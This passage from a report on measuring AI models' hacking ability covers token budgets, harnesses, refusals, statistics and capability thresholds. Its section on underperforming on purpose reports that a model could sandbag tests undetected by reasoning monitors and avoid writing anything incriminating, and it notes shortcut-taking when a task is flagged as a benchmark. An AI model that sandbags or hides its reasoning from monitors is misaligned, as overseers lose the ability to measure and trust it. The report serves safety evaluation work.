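To remedy contamination, He and colleagues recommend live or regularly refreshed tasks. Live contests supply new challenges that testers don't have to write, and hundreds take place each year. Not all of them suit CTFusion, which works with a common contest platform called CTFd. Of the 192 online contests between January and August 2025, 45 were known to use CTFd. Contests also typically last only about two days, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs enough times to calculate reliable margins of error.

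Once a contest ends, players publish their solutions, so its challenges become as exposed as those in any old benchmark. Testers then need a different contest, perhaps a harder one, for a model released the following year. They could test an older model on the same contest for comparison, but only if that model is still available. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their experiment with the stricter prompt because Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

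## Can a failed test show that the model lacks the ability?

Leaked solutions and shortcuts make a model look better at hacking than it is, but failed runs can make it look worse. Suppose an agent works on Lantern until its budget runs out and never reads the administrator's note. It scores zero, the same as a model that knew nothing about websites would.

A genuine success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure is. If an agent breaks into Lantern by a real attack even once, the model has the ability under at least one set of conditions, even if later runs fail. In the notation used earlier, *p*(*W*, *H*, *T*, *B*) is above zero for one harness *H* and one budget *B*. A failed run may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the budget was too small, the harness lost an important clue, the prompt was misleading, the model refused to attack, or the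 run was unlucky. To show that the model can't break in, a tester would need evidence that *p* is close to zero for every harness and budget an attacker might use.

Opacity makes failures harder to interpret, because nobody can confirm from a model's weights that an ability is missing. The trace shows some causes, such as a refusal or a run that hit its limit. But when an agent spends the whole run on wrong ideas, the trace doesn't show whether a different prompt or another hour would have led it to the right one. The probes described earlier even found information about code security in the models that was missing from their answers.

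Testers therefore try to get a model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. They may raise the budget, improve the harness, reword the prompt or switch off the model's refusals. The more of this they have done, the more strongly a remaining failure suggests that the model lacks the ability.

### Runs that stop too early

Testers used to set fairly low budgets because raising them rarely changed the result. Older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly added expense. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported that this was no longer true after rerunning part of their private task collections with far larger budgets (50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). Both used harnesses that condensed the record of a long run.

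AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as failures. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. The budget in this example grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. The trend must flatten eventually, because a success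 rate can't exceed 100%, but a tester doesn't know in advance where.

At 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000, and a tester comparing several models would have to pay this for each one. AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

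A larger token budget also improves results on cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The models were released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no technical skill to get this improvement, only money for the tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. The best run at any budget completed 22 of the 32 steps.

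*More compute, more capability* reports that later models finished the range, but none that AISI tested did so with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 10 million would still report that no model could take over the simulated company.

It would help to know when a larger budget has stopped making a difference. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a simple measure for this. If *y*(*B*) is the score at budget *B* and *C* is the largest budget tested, the remaining rate of growth is

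*g* = (*y*(*C*) − *y*(*C*/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

The value *g* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept growing as it did over the last doubling of the budget. A model whose success rate rose from 58% to 60% in that doubling has a *g* of about 6.6. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if *g* is below 1, a gain of less than 0.3 points in the last doubling.

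They applied this to seven benchmarks, two of which test hacking. On 71 CTF challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run, all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, three of the five models' scores were still rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the attack, seemingly because it could get no further, whereas Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

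A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but it still applies to only one set-up. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns or poor handling of long inputs can also flatten a curve. They used one simple, general harness and regard their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Results on the other benchmarks suggest that small token budgets are a particular problem for hacking tests. On HealthBench, which asks medical questions, the scores of all six models tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, run tools and check its own work. An agent attacking a website can do all of this, because it can try an idea and see how the server responds.

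### What a success costs

Testers cannot raise the budget indefinitely, so Irregular proposed using cost per success to help decide how much to spend. This is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes.

Suppose testers run an agent 100 times on a harder version of Lantern and let each run spend up to $50. A run ends when the agent succeeds or has spent the $50. One run succeeds after $1, 19 after an average of $4, ten after an average of $8, and another ten after an average of $25. The testers can then calculate what would have happened under lower limits.

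| Limit per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $477 | $24 |
| $10 | 30 | $857 | $29 |
| $50 | 40 | $3,407 | $85 |

With a limit of $1, the testers pay for 99 runs that end before the agent makes progress. With a limit of $5, many of those runs succeed, so the cost per success falls sharply. Above $5, a growing share of the money goes to runs where the agent made an early mistake or that it can't complete at any price. Raising the limit from $5 to $10 costs an extra $380 and produces ten more successes, at $38 each. The average cost per success rises because the previous average was $24. The last ten successes cost $255 each.

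AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point, where they get the most information without overspending. This is sensible for estimating what an attack costs, but it can understate the danger from an attacker willing to spend more. At $5 the agent in the example succeeds 20% of the time, half as often as at $50. With a $5 limit, it would score zero on a task that it only ever solved after spending $20. An intelligence service trying to get into one particular network might be willing to pay $85 or even $255 for a success.

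### Time horizons under a token limit

AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, a measure like the one METR uses for software tasks. Each task in AISI's collection of short, self-contained challenges has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

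In its simplest form, the calculation fits a curve to each model's results,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *h*,

where *h* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's success rate. The number *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is log 4, so the 80% horizon is the *h* for which *a* − *b* log *h* = log 4. To estimate *b*, the tester needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing.

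Few such tasks remain for recent models. AISI's collection has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit partly to compare models over time and partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what the models can do.

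Low token limits understate ability by a large margin. For the best current models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described. Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. AISI has put The Last Ones, which it does not use to estimate horizons, at 14 hours in one publication and roughly 20 in another.

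A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that, across its CTF challenges and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew roughly in proportion to *h*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *h* is the time a person takes to do the task and *k* is between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person 20 times as long would need about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. With a low limit, an agent can still finish short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, so the fitted curve of success against task length falls too early.

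The token limit also affects how fast the field seems to advance. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens than older ones do, so a low limit hides more of their ability.

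### One model in fifteen harnesses

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much ability a harness can hide, because the 13 attack systems and two plain coding agents in their main comparison all ran on the same DeepSeek model. Each system attempted 22 web challenges twice. A success earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, for a maximum score of 130.

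| Harness | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI (plain coding agent) | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code (plain coding agent) | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
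| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

One model earned 42 of the 54 points in CTFSOLVER but solved no medium challenge in 18 attempts with a version of PentestGPT that runs without a human operator. A tester who had only the PentestGPT harness might have concluded that the model couldn't solve challenges of that difficulty.

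The traces explain some of the low scores. H-Pentest began replacing older material with a summary at 6,400 tokens, before the agent could follow up many of its clues. CHYing kept only the last ten messages, so the agent lost early discoveries and repeated things it had already tried. Tinyctfer made the model write a Python script for each test of a website. On one challenge, its record showed only that an attempt had been blocked, while the plain Claude Code agent saw the site's full reply, which contained a hint about what the site was filtering out.

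The traces also show why Cruiser did so much better without its library of security knowledge. The library contained example passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at the login page. Without them, it found the right password through its own tests. Peng and colleagues also reran five other systems without a library. LuaN1aoAgent rose from 83 to 90, CyberStrikeAI from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest from 48 to 49, while CTFSOLVER fell from 88 to 84 and XBow-Competition from 77 to 71. A single success on a hard challenge is worth five points, so most of these changes could be luck. But CTFSOLVER clearly lost one challenge because it no longer had its library, which included a working test for the known web server flaw that the challenge was built on.

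Other runs failed because the agent stopped at a false flag. One website displayed an encoded string that decoded to a joke about "script kiddies", novices who use other people's attack tools. Agents in three systems took it for the flag. In some runs, the harness wrongly ended the attempt because it found a placeholder such as "flag{...}" in the model's own text. Peng and colleagues write that eight of the 13 systems produced invented flags, though their table of cases lists only six. The problem also occurred with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so it isn't limited to DeepSeek's model.

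In one case from SickHackShark, the agent had to combine two flaws to solve a challenge. It got the combination to work with a harmless test file containing a made-up flag, but when the site displayed the file's contents, the agent mistook its own text for the real flag. The run counted as a failure although the difficult part of the attack had succeeded.

### Do stronger models make the harness irrelevant?

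On that challenge, DeepSeek's model completed the whole attack in only five of 30 runs. Tinyctfer, CyberStrikeAI and XBow-Competition failed both times with this model. All three solved the challenge reliably after Peng and colleagues replaced it with Opus 4.6, so a strong model can make up for a weak harness. But each of the plain coding agents had solved the challenge once with DeepSeek's model, so the earlier failures did not show that the model lacked the ability.

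The harness still affected the stronger models, and it could change which of two scored higher. In XBow-Competition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 and DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 scored 68. In CTFSOLVER, Gemini scored 84 and DeepSeek scored 91. Gemini earned 15 points on hard challenges in XBow-Competition and none in CTFSOLVER, largely because CTFSOLVER limits each agent to 30 rounds. In one run, the agent had identified the flaw and found where to use it when it ran out of rounds.

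GPT-5.2 had a different problem in XBow-Competition, which ends a run as soon as the model replies without requesting a tool. On some challenges, GPT-5.2 wrote a summary after about 20 of its 100 rounds, and this ended the run. It scored 55, against 74 in CTFSOLVER. An attacker could simply tell the model to carry on, even if one counts this lack of persistence as a weakness of the model. Similarly, the harness that McFadyen and colleagues used for their non-hacking benchmarks prompts the model after each submission to refine its answer or try a different approach.

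Testers who want to report what a model can't do should therefore try more than one harness. A plain coding agent with a short prompt is an easy one to include.

### Models that refuse

A model may also fail a hacking test because its developer trained it to refuse. On a set of prompts designed to get around this training, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but a tester with ordinary access could find that it achieves less because it refuses more often. The results OpenAI published for Astra come from a special form of access for security work, not from the version most customers use.

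The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more shortly before release. The first test measures what the model can do, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. A low score on the second test is evidence only about users who can't get past the safeguards, not about attackers who have the weights and can train the refusals away.

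A developer can measure ability with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. Testers without such a version sometimes adjust the score by counting only the questions that the model answered. On a biology test in Astra's system card, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI made the adjustment by leaving out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions.

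Excluding refused questions from the score assumes that the model would have done equally well on them, but they may be the most dangerous questions and perhaps also the hardest. This method suits long hacking runs even less, because a model may work for hours and refuse only at the final step. Excluding the run would discard everything the model had achieved, and counting it as a failure would understate the model's ability.

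Helpful-only versions can also understate a model's ability. On a task about predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, while the helpful-only version scored 0.35 even without refusals. OpenAI used the higher result. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should likewise run both versions.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In peralice's experiment, described earlier, a line in the prompt saying that a task was part of a benchmark changed how often Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts. A model that recognises a test might also change how hard it tries. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". It is a problem mainly for negative results, since a model can fail deliberately but can't produce a working exploit without the necessary skill.

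OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without the systems that monitor its written reasoning detecting it. Astra also controls that reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating. These findings come largely from experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can hide its ability when instructed to, but not that it does so without such instructions. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

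OpenAI also looks for metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. The company stresses that it measures only what the model writes. This method would miss a model that recognised a test but didn't mention it.

A tester could look for suspicious results, such as a model solving hard tasks but failing easier ones of the same kind. But uneven results often have innocent causes. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks, even though they are better on average. Someone with access to the weights could also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rose more than such brief training could plausibly explain, the model probably already had the skill. If the score didn't jump, that would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, because the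 training might have been ineffective.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed a threshold

Many developers have published thresholds for dangerous abilities and promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. For hacking, most use some version of two thresholds described by the Frontier Model Forum. A model reaches one if it enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out complete attacks without human help.

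A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws at every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, all without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had its experts test Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did in another 12 hours.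 On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after a day, it would have recorded a failure. The successes were strong evidence because OpenAI had checked the exploits and the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI still had to use judgement to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems. It also relied on benchmarks and on outside tests by Irregular, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34.

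Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Its tests had different targets and conditions from OpenAI's. For instance, Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet. The failures therefore don't contradict OpenAI's finding or invalidate the successes in its own tests. They are a reason to doubt that Astra can break into any well-protected system, but the Critical level doesn't require that much.

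### What would show that a model is below the threshold?

It is harder for a developer to show that a model has not reached a threshold than to show that it has. OpenAI rated Sol at its High level, one below Critical, so it had to judge that Sol's failures reflected a real lack of ability. But the test on recent browser flaws showed that limiting Sol to 300 turns could cut its score by about half.

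A low score on one benchmark isn't enough to show that a model lacks an ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination would be sufficient. It adds that developers elicit abilities in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

Failures on easier tasks can be more informative than failures on the dangerous task itself. If a model can't write an exploit even when the tester describes the flaw, supplies the source code and allows many attempts, it is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws without help. OpenAI argues similarly about biology. It regards the protein task as more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model lacks more dangerous skills. This argument depends on the easier task being a necessary step toward the dangerous one. An agent that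 can't exploit flaws in memory handling, for example, may still get into a company's network with a stolen password.

Even on easier tasks, failures show inability only if they persist under serious elicitation. The testers should have used several harnesses and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The success rate should have stayed near zero as the budget grew to what a well-funded attacker would spend, over enough runs to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. The testers should also have looked for signs of sandbagging. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for such tests by checking when additional tokens stop enabling a model to solve new tasks.

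A developer can also act before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra because early results were so strong. The company then paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In Cen and Alur's terms, OpenAI had stopped presuming that the model was safe before it concluded, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level.

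Even a well-supported negative finding applies only to the attackers, budgets and harnesses the testers considered, and it can go out of date quickly. Tokens become cheaper, so more people can afford long runs, and someone may publish a better harness. The developer may also improve the model without changing its name. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model did not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI later received a newer version of the model and reports that this version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

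## How many runs are needed to trust a success rate?

Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but another ten might have produced one success or six. The 30% is an estimate of the true rate, the rate the agent would approach over a very large number of attempts.

### Why identical runs differ

The best-known cause is the random choice of tokens. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

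*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

Runs still differ at temperature zero because computers round their results, which means the order of additions can change a sum. In a 16-bit number format that many models use, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect across 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. At temperature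 zero, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With a more precise 32-bit format, its accuracy didn't vary.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability about six percentage points higher than "have" on one set-up, but on another "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding differences also affect runs above temperature zero, mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

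People who rent access to a model can't control these conditions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, Horace He traced the problem to server load. Willison (2025) quotes the post's central point, that the batch size changes unpredictably with demand. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the batch affects the order of additions. A tester's result can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the same server.

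One different token can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. For one agent, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

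The target also adds randomness. Happe and Cito point out that real exploits often work only some of the time. An attack on EternalBlue, a well-known Windows vulnerability, has a low chance of success and can crash the machine, which makes that route unavailable for the rest of the run. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that timeouts and changing data also make results vary. Testers can fix the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, but this controls neither the target nor the server. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some repeats but not in others.

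Removing all this randomness would not help much. If an agent were perfectly repeatable, five runs would be identical, and the tester would learn only whether that one path led to the flag. Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent perform worse. One coding model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero.

### One target, attacked 400 times

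In their survey of penetration testing, He and colleagues cite an experiment that repeated the same attack 100 times per agent and found success rates from 25% to 85%. They present this range as evidence that single runs are unreliable. They also say the experiment used five agents and 400 runs in total, but five agents with 100 runs each would make 500.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* by Galip Erdem covers four models. Each model attacked a machine with three deliberately weak services: a website, a remote login and a file server. The prompt and the harness stayed the same, and each run could last up to 25 turns.

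| Model | Runs that exploited all three services, out of 100 | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | The model gave up early (8) or ran out of turns (7). |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server errors disrupted the run (39). |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | The model ran out of turns (23) or declared the attack complete too soon (21). |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | The model declared the attack complete too soon (52), gave up early (20) or ran out of turns (3). |

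The range from 25% to 85% reflects differences between models, and it would be just as wide if Erdem had measured every rate perfectly. Each model's results also varied between repeats, with many successes and many failures under nearly the same conditions. If a tester ran Gemini and qwen once each, the probability that only Gemini would succeed is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%. In most of the remaining cases, both would succeed or both would fail.

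One early decision could greatly affect the outcome of a Gemini run. The target ignored a common kind of network probe, so an ordinary scan reported that the machine seemed to be down. In eight of the 100 runs, Gemini treated the machine as down and stopped. In the other 92, it continued and exploited at least two of the three services.

Claude's 61% success rate reflects server errors more than the model's ability. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the experiment and rejected 91 of 1,135 requests, which the harness didn't retry. An earlier draft of the paper wrongly described these errors as refusals by the model. By Erdem's counts, all 58 runs without such an error succeeded. The comparison is also flawed because the harness left Claude at a temperature of 1.0 but set the other models to 0.3.

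The server errors also became more common as the experiment went on. Claude exploited the website in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Repeating the experiment in a quieter week could have given a very different rate, no matter how many runs Erdem had made the first time.

### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose an agent breaks into Lantern 25% of the time. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%, so nearly one in four testers who ran it five times would report a success rate of zero.

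A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a 95% interval as a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For success rates, an exact method guarantees at least this coverage. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of getting at most the observed number of successes, or at least that number, would be below 2.5%. With no successes in five runs, the upper limit is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> = 0.025, about 52%.

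| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 73.5% to 100% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 17% to 35% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

Three successes in five runs on Lantern are consistent with many different true success rates. Three in ten on Cooling Tower show that the model can complete the range, but don't settle whether it usually does. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

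Showing that a success rate is close to zero takes many runs. A tester needs 72 failures without a success to bring the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. The AI Security Institute paid an average of $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, so 72 such runs on a single task would cost $720.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and share the same true rate. Claude's runs in Erdem's experiment did not meet these assumptions, because one period of heavy demand spoiled many of them at once.

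### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who can try again cares less about the success rate of one attempt than about pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single task with a true success rate of *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The agent that succeeds 25% of the time has a pass@5 of 76%. Its chance of succeeding in all five attempts, which Bjarnason and colleagues report as pass^k, is *p*<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%. Pass@k suits an attacker who can fail without consequences, but it overstates the chance of success if a failed attempt crashes the target or alerts its owner.

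Testers don't know *p*, and putting the observed rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. If many testers each gave the 25% agent five runs and calculated pass@5 this way, their answers would average 61% instead of 76%. An unbiased estimate from *m* runs with *c* successes, where *m* is at least *k*, is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With three successes in ten runs, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. It is still very uncertain. The interval of 7% to 65% for the success rate translates into a pass@5 of anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

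For a benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because they can't derive it from the average success rate. One coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had an average success rate of 34.4%. If it had that chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88%. Its measured pass@5 was 52.9%, and it succeeded in all five attempts on an estimated 15.5% of tasks, so it evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

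### More runs or more tasks?

When tasks differ this much, the choice of tasks also affects the score. Suppose a tester draws *N* unrelated tasks at random from a large pool and runs the agent *m* times on each. The variance of the average score is

*V*<sub>tasks</sub>/*N* + *V*<sub>runs</sub>/(*Nm*),

where *V*<sub>tasks</sub> measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> how much results vary between runs on the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second part.

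If the agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks in the pool and a 10% chance on the other half, then *V*<sub>tasks</sub> is 0.16 and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is 0.09. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 12.9 points |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 10.9 points |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 10.4 points |
| 75 | 1 | 75 | 5.8 points |

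In Happe and Cito's review, the median number of tasks is 15 and the median number of runs per task is five. Running 75 different tasks once each would take the same 75 runs and nearly halve the standard error, while 1,500 runs on the original 15 tasks would barely reduce it. But a tester who only wants to know how well the agent does on those 15 tasks can ignore *V*<sub>tasks</sub>, and five runs of each then give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

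New tasks help less if they resemble the old ones. The 262 programs in SRE-Bench, for example, come from only 19 originals. A model that understands one version of a program will probably do well on the others. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has *s* tasks and the correlation between results in the same cluster is *ρ*, then *N* tasks carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*s* − 1)*ρ*)

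unrelated ones. The clusters in SRE-Bench have about 14 programs on average. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the 262 programs would be worth about 35 unrelated ones. If a model always solved either every version of a program or none, they would be worth 19. An error bar that treats all 262 as unrelated would then be nearly four times too narrow. With clusters of similar size, a tester can avoid this by averaging the results within each cluster and calculating the error from the 19 averages.

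### Comparing two models

Comparing models on the same tasks removes much of the effect of task difficulty, because a hard task lowers both scores. Suppose model A solves 26 of 40 tasks and model B solves 18, with one run per task. If the tester treats the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the 20-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

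Now suppose both models solved the same 17 tasks and both failed on 13. Their results differed only on the other ten, of which A solved nine. If the models were equally good on every task, each of those ten would be as likely to be solved by A alone as by B alone. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would then be 22/1,024, or about 2%. The scores are the same as before, but the paired comparison gives stronger evidence that A is better.

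A single pass through the tasks can still mislead if something affects the whole pass, such as an overloaded server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a significance test that compared one run of each method. The test was correct about those two runs but could not show that the methods differed.

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives methods for paired comparisons and for planning sample sizes, and newer work applies such methods to agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. Even with 500 tasks, the gap between an agent's best and worst pass was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about nine passes per agent, and a one-point improvement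 requires 36. For a ten-point improvement, one pass may be enough. These figures assume 500 tasks per pass, so nine passes give 4,500 attempts per agent, and nine runs on a small hacking testbed would be far less informative.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on the same task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were still enough to improve the delivered program, because a user can keep the best attempt that follows the rules. An attacker has the same advantage over a tester, since one working exploit is enough.

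### When are five runs enough?

Happe and Cito's minimum of five runs, which comes from common practice, is enough for some claims but not others. One verified success shows that an agent can do a task, but five failures are weak evidence that it can't, because an agent with a 10% success rate fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

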